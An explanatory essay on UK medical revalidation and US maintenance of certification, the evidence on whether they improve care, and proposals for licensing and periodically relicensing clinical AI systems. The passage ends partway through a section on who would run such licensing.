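# Medical revalidation and maintenance of certification as a model for relicensing deployed AI

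## How do doctors renew their licences and certificates?

Doctors in the United Kingdom keep their licence to practise through revalidation, normally once every five years. Maintenance of certification, or MOC, is the set of requirements that most American specialists must meet to keep a certificate from their specialty board. Both require working doctors to show, often decades after medical school, that they are still up to date. The two are easily confused, but only revalidation renews a licence to practise.

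A medical licence is legal permission to practise. In the UK, the profession's regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), issues the licence, which entitles a doctor to prescribe, sign death certificates and treat NHS patients, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026). In the US, state medical boards issue licences. *Maintenance of Licensure and the Medical Profession* (2003) says these cover the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", so the licence itself does not stop a psychiatrist from practising heart surgery.

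Board certification is a specialty board's statement that a doctor meets its standard in a field such as surgery or ophthalmology. The law does not require it, but nearly one million American doctors have obtained a certificate from one of the 24 boards that belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), and close to 800,000 have maintained it, according to *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025).

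Certification is voluntary, but doctors maintain it because hospitals and insurers look for it. Many health insurers want to see a certificate before they contract with a doctor, and a doctor outside the insurers' networks can struggle to find patients. Hospitals use certificates to decide who may admit and treat patients. The ABMS review of the programme (2024) cites a 2018 survey of 850 hospital credentialing staff, in which 71% said their hospital required certification, but only 40% said it required participation in maintenance of certification (MOC). More than 40% said they allowed exceptions. Plenty of doctors manage without a certificate, but many jobs are closed to them.

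### Where UK revalidation came from

For most of the twentieth century, British doctors stayed on the medical register until they retired or died, unless somebody complained. In the 1990s the General Medical Council (GMC) added tests of competence for doctors whose practice looked poor, but nobody checked other doctors, because the tests reached only those whom someone had already reported, as Ian Gilmore of the Royal College of Physicians pointed out in 2001.

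Two scandals made that hard to defend. In 2001, a public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. An anaesthetist there had spent years trying to get colleagues to look at the death rates. In January 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 of his patients. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Dame Janet Smith, later estimated that he had killed around 250 people.

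The GMC began work on revalidation in 1999, and its members voted for it by a substantial majority the following year, according to *Annex III General Medical Council and General Dental Council revalidation schemes*, part of LETR's review of legal training. Under the early plan described in *Maintenance of Licensure and the Medical Profession*, every doctor would keep a folder of evidence and discuss it at a yearly appraisal. Every fifth year, a local group would review the whole folder and tell the GMC whether the doctor should keep practising.

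The GMC then weakened the plan. Under its revised version, most doctors could revalidate largely by showing that they had taken part in appraisals at a properly managed workplace. The Shipman Inquiry strongly criticised this in its fifth report, in December 2004. Parliament had defined revalidation as an evaluation of a doctor's fitness to practise. Appraisal was a supportive conversation between colleagues, with no pass mark, meant to help the doctor develop, so even five in a row did not amount to an evaluation. The government shelved the launch, which had been due in April 2005.

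Revalidation did not begin until December 2012. The main addition was the responsible officer, a senior doctor with a legal duty to make a recommendation on each doctor. The responsible officer is usually the medical director of the organisation where the doctor works. This partly answers Dame Janet's complaint, since a named person now has to make a judgement, but that judgement still rests mostly on appraisals.

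### One UK cycle, step by step

Each year the doctor gathers evidence about their work and takes it to an appraiser, normally another doctor with training in the role. The discussion is supposed to cover everything the doctor does that needs a licence, including private work and work for other employers. The GMC asks for six types of supporting information:

- continuing professional development, meaning courses, reading and other learning
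- quality improvement activity, such as an audit of the doctor's own results
- significant events, where something went wrong and harmed a patient or could have done
- feedback from patients
- feedback from colleagues
- compliments and complaints

Doctors must collect feedback from patients and from colleagues at least once in each five-year cycle, usually by questionnaire. The other kinds of evidence come up at appraisal more or less every year. Doctors must also explain what they learned from the evidence and what they changed. At the end of the appraisal, the doctor and appraiser agree a development plan, and the appraiser writes a summary.

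Those summaries go to the responsible officer, who also sees information from the organisation's own systems, such as complaints or unusual results. As the doctor's revalidation date approaches, the officer sends the GMC one of three recommendations.

The officer has three options. The first is to recommend revalidation, which means the doctor has taken part in appraisal, has supplied the evidence, and has no unresolved concerns that should delay renewal. The second is to recommend deferral, either because evidence is missing (a doctor back from maternity leave may not have had time to collect patient feedback) or because a local investigation is still running. Deferral is formally neutral, and the doctor keeps the licence and gets a new date, generally within a year. The third is to report that the doctor has not engaged, which the officer should do only when the doctor has had fair chances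 to take part and has not taken them.

None of these options lets the officer report that a doctor is not good enough. An officer who believes a doctor is dangerous is meant to refer them to the GMC's fitness to practise process immediately rather than wait for the fifth year. Revalidation therefore has no real equivalent of a failed exam, except for a small group of doctors who have no responsible officer or other approved person to vouch for them. These doctors report directly to the GMC, which can make them sit a written assessment.

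The GMC makes the final decision, and it nearly always follows the recommendation. Most doctors revalidate, a sizeable minority have a deferral first, and reports of non-engagement are rare. If the GMC starts to withdraw a licence, the doctor has 28 days to make representations, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. In the same article, Jane Lothian, who chaired Northumberland's committee of local GPs, said she had been very apprehensive about revalidation but it wasn't as bad as she had thought. She said "all I did was tick all the boxes I had to".

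Some doctors leave before anyone can make a recommendation about them. *Doctors*, a parliamentary answer by Merron (2026), lists the reasons doctors stated in 2024 for giving up their licence or registration. Revalidation requirements accounted for 11.1%, behind wanting to practise abroad (22.6%) and retirement (13.2%), and 28% gave no usable reason. The 11.1% is hard to interpret. Some of those doctors may have expected trouble revalidating, while others were probably semi-retired or overseas and did not think the paperwork was worth it for a licence they hardly used.

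Fitness to practise is a separate process, triggered by complaints. The GMC assessed 13,465 concerns about doctors in 2025 and closed 12,146 because they fell short of the legal threshold for a full investigation. That left about 1,300 concerns, on a register of 410,566 doctors. The process can end in conditions on a doctor's practice, suspension or removal from the register.

### What the draft General Medical Council Order would change

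The government plans to replace most of the Medical Act 1983, the legal basis for the current system, with a new General Medical Council Order, and published a draft in March 2026. The biggest change for revalidation is that the draft would abolish the separate licence to practise. Currently, a doctor can be on the register without a licence, for example during a career break or after losing it for failing to revalidate. Under the draft, registration itself would carry the right to practise. A doctor who wanted to stay on the register without practising would ask for a "complete restriction" and could be exempt from revalidation while it lasted.

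The draft also renames revalidation "periodic assessment". Article 42 would require the GMC to assess doctors against standards it chooses and to set out the process in its own rules, which may specify the maximum interval between assessments. The article would allow the GMC to keep or drop the five-year cycle and yearly appraisal.

Doctors who fail to complete periodic assessment would face a heavier penalty than they do today, when they would lose their licence but could remain registered. In its response to the consultation, the GMC (2026) welcomed the power to remove doctors from the register if they do not engage with the assessment or cannot show that they meet the standards. It rejected the softer option of placing a complete restriction on doctors who fail to complete the assessment.

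A smaller provision in the draft makes clear that the GMC cannot require doctors to hand over their written reflections for use in a fitness to practise case. This matters because appraisal depends on doctors being frank about their mistakes, which is harder when what they write could be used at their own hearing.

On 3 December 2026 the government reopened the consultation with a revised draft. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) runs until 11 February 2027 and has questions about oversight of the GMC's fitness to practise decisions, but not about revalidation. For now, the 1983 Act, the licence and the existing revalidation cycle remain in place.

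### The American path: from lifetime certificates to quarterly questions

American specialists set up their first certifying board, for ophthalmology, in 1916. For decades the boards assumed that a doctor who had finished training and passed the exams would continue to know enough, so certificates lasted for life, barring misconduct or trouble with the doctor's licence.

Family medicine was the first specialty to issue time-limited certificates instead of lifetime ones. Its board did so from its founding, which the American Board of Medical Specialties dates to 1968. Emergency medicine did the same in 1979. The American Board of Internal Medicine stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990 and put a ten-year limit on new ones. By 1995 every board had some plan for rechecking doctors periodically, and by the mid-2000s all 24 boards issued only time-limited certificates.

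At first, recertifying meant passing an exam every ten years. In 2000 the boards adopted the wider programme called Maintenance of Certification. Part of the motive was a run of research showing that American patients often got care they did not need and missed care they did. Another part was a new framework of six competencies for training doctors, which included communication and professionalism as well as medical knowledge. MOC had four parts:

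1. Professional standing. The doctor must hold an unrestricted medical licence and behave professionally.
2. Lifelong learning and self-assessment. The doctor must keep studying, in ways that fit their own needs.
3. Cognitive expertise. This was the exam.
4. Performance in practice. The doctor must measure some part of their own care and try to improve it.

Under the first part, a doctor needs a licence to hold a certificate, but a doctor who lets the certificate lapse keeps the licence and can still legally treat patients.

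The exam caused the most resentment. Doctors called it expensive and remote from their daily work. Others worried that a test once a decade was far too rare to catch anyone falling behind. It was also a poor way to learn, since doctors did not always find out what they had got wrong.

In 2014 the American Board of Anesthesiology began trying an alternative to the ten-year exam. It sent doctors a few questions at a time throughout the certification cycle, and after each answer it showed them the correct one, with an explanation and references. This approach is called longitudinal assessment. Internal medicine's version, which began in 2022, offers 30 questions a quarter for five years, 600 in all, and doctors can answer them at home using reference books. Many boards also repeat a question that a doctor got wrong, or ask a close variant, to check whether the doctor has learned the answer.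 By 2023 all 24 boards offered some alternative to the ten-year exam, and 18 offered longitudinal assessment. New standards took effect in 2024, and the whole programme is now officially called continuing certification.

The new format has to decide whether doctors keep their certificates and also help them learn, and these aims conflict. A test that decides certification should be secure and the same for everyone, while a test that teaches should be relaxed, give plenty of feedback and repeat material. *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification*, a set of guidelines from the boards' own measurement experts, acknowledges that boards must give up some control over security when people answer questions on a phone at home, and lists 32 measures that might compensate. As good practice for pass-or-fail decisions, it recommends a reliability coefficient of at least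 0.80, on a scale where 1 would mean that the scores contained no random error. Doctors like the new format better, and on the platform that seven boards share, over 95% rate it a helpful learning tool. The guidelines leave the question of whether it makes them better doctors to future research.

### Who is exempt

When the boards ended lifetime certificates, they let doctors who already held one keep it, an exemption known as grandfathering. An internist who certified in 1989 never has to renew that certificate, while one who certified a year later has had to.

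The usual defence of exempting doctors with lifetime certificates is that a board should keep its promises. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it conflicts with the boards' reason for rechecking anyone, which is that knowledge fades with time since training. By that reasoning, the exempt doctors need checking most, because they are the oldest. Few of them volunteer. In a survey of paediatricians with lifetime certificates, 28% of generalists and 13% of subspecialists said they would be willing to take part in maintenance of certification (MOC) for general paediatrics. Yet three quarters of the respondents thought MOC was necessary to keep up to date in paediatrics.

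Revalidation in the UK applied to every licensed doctor, with no exemption for those who had qualified decades earlier. The GMC could require this because it alone issues the licence that doctors need to practise there.

### What an American licence renewal tests

State boards require very little of doctors renewing their licences. Renewal is generally due every one to three years. The doctor pays a fee, answers questions about matters such as criminal convictions and disciplinary action, and in most states declares a certain number of hours of continuing education. There is normally no exam and no review of how the doctor treats patients. In defending its own assessments, ABMS argues that a credential based only on education the doctor has chosen would be a "Certificate of Participation". That is a fair description of how most states renew a licence.

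In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that licensing bodies periodically re-examine doctors. The Texas board endorsed the idea in 2002. Its draft would require doctors to show a current certificate or pass an approved assessment at least every ten years. Nevada considered something similar. In 2010 the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a national framework for "maintenance of licensure", but no state put it into effect.

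Apart from the politics, exams for renewing a licence posed a practical problem, because the licence covers all of medicine and hardly any doctor practises all of it. A general exam would test a dermatologist on childbirth, while a specialty exam would turn a general licence into a specialty one. Around 2000, 12 state medical boards did test experienced doctors who applied to transfer a licence from another state and had not passed a national licensing exam in the previous ten years. Doctors who stayed in the same state did not have to take this test.

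## Do revalidation and maintenance of certification improve care?

Rechecking doctors raises three separate questions that people often confuse: whether the process changes what doctors do, whether it finds unsafe doctors, and whether patients fare better. For example, a doctor can take more courses after an appraisal without any patient benefiting, and an exam can identify weak doctors without improving them. The British evidence is mostly about the first two questions, and the best American evidence is about the third.

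### What doctors do differently

*Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (Archer, Cameron and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest study of revalidation, a three-year evaluation funded by the GMC. The research group, UMbRELLA, analysed GMC records on nearly 281,000 doctors, ran eight surveys, recorded 44 appraisals, interviewed 156 doctors and patient representatives, and read 24 doctors' portfolios. Their evidence shows in detail how the process works. But the researchers did not measure patients' health, and they had no comparison group because revalidation applied to every licensed doctor.

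Revalidation led to more appraisals. Among hospital consultants in England, the annual appraisal rate rose from 64% in 2010 to 88% in 2015/16, according to Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues (2019), *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* Doctors without a settled employer were less likely to have been appraised. In UMbRELLA's 2015 survey, 97.6% of GPs had had an appraisal at some point, compared with only 69.9% of locums, who fill in temporarily at hospitals and practices that are short of doctors.

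That survey drew 26,171 replies, a response rate of about 16%. Of the doctors who had been through an appraisal, 42.4% said the latest one had led them to change their clinical practice, professional behaviour or learning. Most of the changes were to doctors' continuing education, which makes the figure less impressive than it sounds. A few were clinical. An orthopaedic surgeon changed technique and reported less blood loss, and a locum GP made more use of a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood.

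More education could still help patients indirectly. UMbRELLA looked at 26 review articles on continuing education for doctors, and 22 of them found small to moderate changes in knowledge, attitudes, skills or behaviour. But several steps separate an appraisal from a healthier patient, and the survey covers only the first.

The other 57.6% changed nothing, mostly because their appraisal had not identified anything they needed to change. They may already have been good doctors, or their appraisals may not have been thorough. Fewer than half of respondents thought appraisal improved their practice, and only 29.6% disagreed with the statement that revalidation would not improve standards. Because the response rate was so low, the percentages for the whole profession could be quite different.

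Archer and colleagues concluded that revalidation was widely in place but that its effects were less certain. They wrote that it gave doctors a way to document their practice but "may not necessarily improve professional practice". They thought the quality of the appraiser mattered most. They also worried that appraisal software, with its dashboards and traffic lights, was encouraging doctors to treat the exercise as box-ticking.

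American doctors report more change from the newer format of quarterly questions. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,649 endocrinologists who were answering these questions for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), and 1,015 (62%) replied. About 54% said they had changed how they treated patients, or planned to, because of the assessment. The response rate is much higher than UMbRELLA's, but the doctors were still reporting on themselves, and to the board that decides whether they keep their certificates. Many completed the survey through the same website where they answer the board's questions.

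### Whether the process finds unsafe doctors

Many British doctors believe that revalidation is meant to catch bad doctors, but doubt that it can. In the 2015 survey, 46.1% agreed that it would not identify doctors in difficulty any earlier, and 22.9% disagreed. One psychiatrist thought that Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered his patients, would have passed easily. He probably would have, since he could have collected course certificates like any other doctor, but revalidation would still be useful if it caught ordinary problems.

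Appraisers do have concerns about some doctors. The survey included 4,454 appraisers, who had appraised 30,536 doctors in a year. They formally passed on concerns about 1.7% of those doctors. They had concerns about another 5.2% that they did not pass on, and said they had settled most of these within the appraisal. Many of the concerns were about health or the workplace. The survey cannot show how many would have been found without appraisal.

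One appraiser told the researchers about deliberately leaving out the standard warning that appraisers must report serious concerns to the GMC, because doctors would stop speaking openly if they heard it. The Shipman Inquiry raised this difficulty with using a supportive conversation as an evaluation.

If revalidation led employers to deal with problems early, they should later refer fewer doctors to the GMC's fitness to practise process. Referrals from employers rose between 2009 and 2012, as revalidation approached, and then fell back to their earlier level. Archer and colleagues found no statistical evidence that earlier detection reduced referrals further.

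The revalidation decisions also reveal little about competence. By the end of November 2017, the GMC had approved recommendations to revalidate 184,101 doctors. It had deferred 42,561 because evidence was missing and 1,636 because a local process was unfinished, and had withdrawn 3,840 licences because doctors failed to engage with revalidation.

Deferrals fell unevenly across the profession. UMbRELLA compared the odds of deferral between groups, adjusting for other characteristics such as age and type of job:

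| Group | Odds of deferral | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.83 | Women |
| Under 30 | 2.00 | Aged 40 to 49 |
| Aged 70 and over | 1.65 | Aged 40 to 49 |
| Trainees | 3.36 | Doctors on the specialist register |
| Black doctors | 1.69 | White doctors |
| Asian doctors | 1.11 | White doctors |
| Qualified elsewhere in the European Economic Area | 1.60 | Qualified in the UK |

Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. A trainee's revalidation date normally follows the expected end of training, so it moves when training overruns, and maternity leave may account for part of the gap between women and men. The ethnic gaps are harder to explain. They also appear in deferrals due to an unfinished local process, where the odds for Black doctors were 1.80 times those for white doctors, and the odds for Asian doctors were 1.44 times as high. The study could not determine whether the cause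 is bias, differences in working conditions or something else, and it recommends more research. A deferral is officially neutral, but that is less reassuring if some groups are consistently deferred more often.

Revalidation could also protect patients without anyone making an adverse decision, if weak doctors left practice because they expected to face it. Gutacker and colleagues tested this by tracking 19,334 consultants who were working in English NHS hospitals in 2008/09. Over several years, 3,452 of them stopped treating NHS inpatients.

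After revalidation began, consultants still waiting for their first recommendation left at 2.33 times the earlier rate, adjusted for age and other factors. But the government was also reorganising the NHS and cutting the limit on tax-favoured pension savings at the time, which gave senior doctors another reason to retire.

To separate these influences, the researchers looked at consultants who had already received a positive recommendation. They too were leaving at 1.85 times the earlier rate. If that increase reflects every influence other than revalidation, the gap between 1.85 and 2.33 is the effect of revalidation. This approach is reasonable but depends heavily on that assumption. A consultant who already planned to retire the following year had little reason to assemble a portfolio first, so some of the gap may be retirements that came a few months early.

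The consultants who left do not seem to have been worse doctors than those who stayed. Gutacker and colleagues compared the two groups' patients on deaths within 30 days of admission, before and after revalidation began. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant change in the difference between the groups. The study does not support the idea that revalidation removed dangerous consultants, although death rates are a crude measure of a doctor's quality and some of those who left may have moved to private hospitals.

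American boards have better evidence that an exam can identify doctors at higher risk. A 2018 study covered 47,971 general internists (specialists in adult medicine) who first certified between 1990 and 2003. Those who did not pass the maintenance exam within ten years were about twice as likely to face later discipline from a state medical board as those who did. Among doctors who took the exam, those with higher scores faced less discipline. The number of continuing education hours a state required made no measurable difference to discipline.

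The boards often cite findings like this in defence of MOC, but a link between passing and good conduct does not show that testing causes good conduct. Even if the exam taught nobody anything, careful, knowledgeable doctors would still pass more often and get into less trouble. A drinking problem, for example, might lead a doctor to miss the exam and later lose their licence, and making that doctor sit the exam would not cure the problem.

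To address this, the researchers adjusted for how professional each doctor had seemed during training, and the link remained. They also noted that doctors who failed the exam were disciplined at similar rates to doctors who never took it, which suggests that knowledge matters and not only willingness to take the exam. I think that is a fair argument, but it leaves open whether the exam added to doctors' knowledge.

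The exam could be used to find unsafe doctors even if it doesn't improve their care, as long as it predicts who they are, but its predictions about individuals are weak. Only about 2% of the internists were disciplined, so even at double the risk, the great majority of those who failed or skipped the exam were never disciplined.

### Whether patients fare better

The best test of whether MOC itself helps patients is a natural experiment. The internal medicine board exempted doctors who certified before 1990, so two nearly identical groups of doctors faced different requirements. In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement…*, Gray and colleagues (2014) compared 956 general internists who certified in 1991, and had to complete MOC in 2001, with 974 who certified in 1989 and never had to.

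The study followed patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The 1991 group treated 84,215 of these patients in 2001, and the 1989 group treated 69,830. The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. The researchers measured these in 1999–2000, before the requirement took effect, and again in 2002–2005, then compared how much the rate had risen in each group. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as patients getting older, should cancel out.

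| Per year | Before (1999–2000) | After (2002–2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients, MOC required | 37.9 | 61.8 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients, exempt | 37.0 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient, MOC required | $5,157 | $7,633 |
| Cost per patient, exempt | $5,133 | $7,793 |

Admissions rose by almost the same amount in both groups. After adjustment, the difference was 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more, which makes a large effect in either direction unlikely. Costs grew by $167 less per patient each year in the group that had to complete maintenance of certification, or about 2.5% of the average cost.

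This design is strong because the doctors did not choose their group. In most studies of MOC, the doctors who take part may be keener or more able than those who do not. Here the year of certification determined who had to take part, and there is little reason to think that internists who certified in 1989 differed much from those who certified in 1991.

The study's results may not apply to the quarterly questions that came later, because maintenance of certification at the time meant passing an exam and completing some study modules. The doctors were only about ten years past certification, while the case for rechecking is strongest for those who trained several decades ago. Avoidable admissions are also a narrow measure that would not reflect a faster cancer diagnosis or better-managed depression.

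The cost result is harder to interpret. In MDedge's *Studies: MOC saves money, may not improve quality of care*, Gray suggested that studying for the exam had taught doctors to order fewer low-value tests and make fewer referrals. That is plausible, but the study did not establish it. Gray and several of his co-authors worked for the internal medicine board, which has an interest in the answer. Their finding on admissions is easier to trust because it didn't help their employer. The cost finding suited the board much better, so I would want other researchers to repeat it.

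The same issue of JAMA carried a smaller comparison by researchers who declared no conflicts of interest. *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification…* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 71 internists whose certificates expire with 34 who held lifetime ones. All worked at four hospitals run by Veterans Affairs, the federal health system for military veterans. The study found no significant differences between the groups on ten measures, such as blood pressure control and screening for bowel cancer.

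This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers a single year, with no before-and-after comparison. The doctors with lifetime certificates had certified about 30 years earlier and the others about 15, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for experience when the groups barely overlap. The Veterans Affairs system also monitors the performance of all its doctors, so MOC may add less there.

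The evidence from surgery is also disappointing for MOC. Xu, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Board certification, MOC, and surgical complications*, analysed 1.9 million operations on Medicare patients by 14,598 surgeons. Board-certified surgeons had 21% lower odds of being in the worst tenth for complications. But the published version, *Association Between Board Certification, Maintenance of Certification, and Surgical Complications* (2019), found no link between completing MOC and complication rates in orthopaedics or urology.

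One possible reason, which the researchers raised, is that MOC did not directly test how well a surgeon operates. Another is that practically every surgeon who had to complete MOC did so, which left mainly surgeons with lifetime certificates for comparison. The American Board of Medical Specialties funded the work, so this is another null result from the boards' own side.

The newest studies use scores from ABIM's quarterly multiple-choice questions and appear much more favourable. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors and over 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays.

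However, the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors started answering the questions, so the assessment cannot have prevented any of them. The study is good evidence that the scores measure something important about a doctor, but it provides no evidence that taking the assessment makes doctors better.

ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes an analysis of 7,089 internists and nearly 900,000 patients. Among patients of the highest scorers, 28.6% received at least one of 25 services that rarely help, such as prostate cancer blood tests for men of 75 and over, compared with 31% among patients of the lowest scorers. Like the previous study, this one doesn't show whether the assessment changes care. The lead author, Jonathan Vandergrift of ABIM, said further study was needed to learn whether doctors who raise their scores go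 on to order fewer of these services. The team hopes to follow doctors through the full five-year cycle, which would be a closer test of the assessment's effect on care.

### The argument over cost

The time and money spent on rechecking are hard to defend without clear evidence of benefit. Doctors in a UK survey reported spending an average of 26.4 hours preparing for and attending their latest appraisal, according to Gutacker and colleagues. *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* gives the Department of Health's estimate for the whole of revalidation as £97 million a year.

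The best-known US estimate is Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi's (2015) *Cost Analysis* of ABIM's programme. Their model put the total cost at $5.7 billion over ten years, or $23,607 per doctor, according to *Maintaining Medical Certification at Valuable Time Cost*. About 90% of that was the value of doctors' time, some 32.7 million hours. That is roughly 14 hours per doctor per year, around half of what British doctors said they spent on an appraisal, although the US figure comes from a model and the British one from doctors' recollections.

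If the savings in the 2014 study were real, they would far exceed the cost of MOC, about $2,400 a year per doctor. Each doctor in the MOC group had about 88 Medicare patients in the sample, and saving $167 on each comes to nearly $15,000 a year. Whether the financial case for MOC is very good or very bad therefore depends on a single result from board employees.

The revolt against MOC began before the $5.7 billion estimate came out. In 2014 ABIM raised its fees and began requiring some activity every two years as well as the exam every ten. Internists went into "open revolt", as Gilman, Miller and Goldstein (2017) put it in *Board Certification*. In February 2015 the board publicly apologised to its doctors and suspended some of the new requirements, but kept the higher fees.

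Those fees made many doctors suspicious of the boards' motives. Brian Drolet and Vickram Tandon examined the 24 boards' 2013 tax filings and found revenue of $263 million and spending of $239 million, according to HealthDay's *Revenue Exceeds Expenditures for Many ABMS Member Boards*. Medscape's *Specialty Boards Profiting From Physician MOC Fees, Study Finds* reported that exam fees supplied 87.7% of the revenue and that the boards' combined net assets had grown from $237 million to $635 million in ten years. The two surgeons argued that non-profit boards had a duty to match their income to their spending.

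The American Board of Medical Specialties replied that the costs were "reasonable", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors' hefty exam fees add to medical boards' coffers*. It has a point about the fees, which averaged $257 a year, far less than the value of the time MOC takes. The conflict of interest is a more serious problem. The boards set the requirements, collect the fees for meeting them, and employ or fund many of the people who study whether the requirements work.

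In 2015 doctors opposed to MOC set up a rival, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), which accepts continuing education in place of repeat exams. Its founder, the cardiologist Paul Teirstein, wrote on the NBPAS website that the Veterans Affairs study supports its position that "MOC has no impact on patient care quality". A comparison of 105 doctors cannot establish that, and NBPAS sells a competing certificate. The 2018 research on discipline also weakens the case for NBPAS's alternative, because it found no benefit from requiring more hours of continuing education.

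## How would a renewable licence for AI work?

Since November 2025, doctors, health policy researchers and a think tank have proposed that the US license AI systems that treat patients, much as states license doctors. The proposals mainly concern autonomous clinical AI, which makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Some include relicensing, in which a system's licence would expire unless it passed a new evaluation.

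The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently reviews medical AI as a type of device. That works best for a product with one manufacturer and one narrow job, such as classifying suspicious spots on a lung. Generative AI can do many jobs, and responsibility for the result is unclear when one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it for medicine and a third adds plug-ins. Eric Bressman and three co-authors made this argument in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025, according to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where Bressman is a senior fellow.

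Bressman's group would license the AI system itself. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in JAMA in April 2026, which Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, contains far more legal detail. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute.

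| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the licence | An AI system, for listed functions and patients | A specific model, for a defined scope in one setting | A company that runs clinical AI |
| Who decides | Ideally a new federal board | A new federal office | A state official, with an advisory board |
| Entry test | Benchmarks, then a supervised pilot | Exam scores at or above the human median, then supervised deployment | State benchmarks, then a provisional licence |
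| Review | Yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, plus clinical results | Renewal every one or two years | Yearly performance reports, with no fixed term for the full licence |
| Failure | Probation, required fixes, suspension or revocation | Licence lapses unless renewed | Probation, fines, suspension or revocation |

The bill's details below come from version 2.0, which the institute published in August 2026. Version 2.1, which followed on 25 September, keeps the two-year provisional licence, the 90-day deadline for the regulator and the human benchmark, according to physician Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

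### A model, a function or a company

Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. A particular AI model would earn a licence for a defined scope of practice there. It might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but a clinician would have to approve any prescription. Cases that looked serious or fell outside the scope would go to a human.

The setting matters because a system can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for spotting a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof that good results from a vendor do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. Under the proposal from Bressman's group, the licence would limit what a system may do, and each hospital's AI committee would decide which of the permitted functions to allow locally. Hospitals already do something similar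 when they grant a surgeon permission to perform particular operations.

Licensing a defined scope also avoids the difficulty of designing a renewal exam for a licence that covers all of medicine. If an AI system is licensed only to manage blood pressure in adults, a regulator at least knows what to test.

The Cicero Institute's bill would license a company, which it calls an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". Whether the company needs a licence would depend on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. It would never need one for AI that only provides information, but always would for fully autonomous AI. Between those extremes, it would not need a licence for AI that advises on a stable chronic condition, but would need one for AI that treats that condition under a doctor's supervision.

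It makes sense to hold a company responsible because it can carry insurance and pay damages, and the bill requires it to have malpractice cover and a bond of at least $50,000. But a company can replace its AI model and keep the same licence. The bill requires the AI to stay within the technical specifications the company submitted, but no clause requires a new evaluation whenever the model changes.

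The bill requires companies to keep a snapshot of every version they deploy for two years, so that auditors can replay a past decision, but it exempts components the company cannot access and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If a product relies on another company's language model, auditors might be unable to replay the part that made the decision.

Bihorac objects to the company licence on different grounds. A doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a decision. Under the bill, software makes the decision and the company holds the licence. The company must appoint a physician as medical director, but that role does not by itself make the physician liable for what the AI does.

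The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, prefers to authorise AI for particular functions. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The AMA's position is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. Bihorac points out that a footnote defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine.

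In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. This is compatible with the October framework, since a system could be permitted to renew prescriptions without being licensed as a physician. Some members wanted stricter limits. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted in March, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers", and for legislation against using AI in place of a physician in prescribing or managing care.

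Doctors have an obvious financial interest in this argument, and the Cicero Institute's bill states that regulation should not protect the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions. Bihorac replies that the bill clearly serves the economic interests of AI companies, for example by capping some damages. Both points are fair, but they don't settle what a licence should cover.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, would grant authority even more narrowly, for a single action within a particular workflow. They define five levels of autonomy, from supplying information to managing care adaptively. The main distinction between levels is whether a person authorises each action before the system carries it out. A hospital could then lower the level of autonomy for one action without switching off the whole system. For example, an AI that started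 making dosing errors might lose permission to send prescriptions but still draft them for a doctor to check.

Licensing each use of an AI system separately is more precise than licensing a company, and a regulator could respond to a problem with one use without depriving patients of the others. It would also mean many more permissions to track. Liu and Liu acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way, and to measure how much work the scheme would create.

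### Who would decide

Bressman's group would prefer a federal digital licensing board. Failing that, they would divide the work among existing bodies. The FDA would assess systems before release, selected health systems would run supervised pilots, and state medical boards would handle complaints and discipline, with a federal body to keep standards consistent. This would spare developers applying to 50 states separately.

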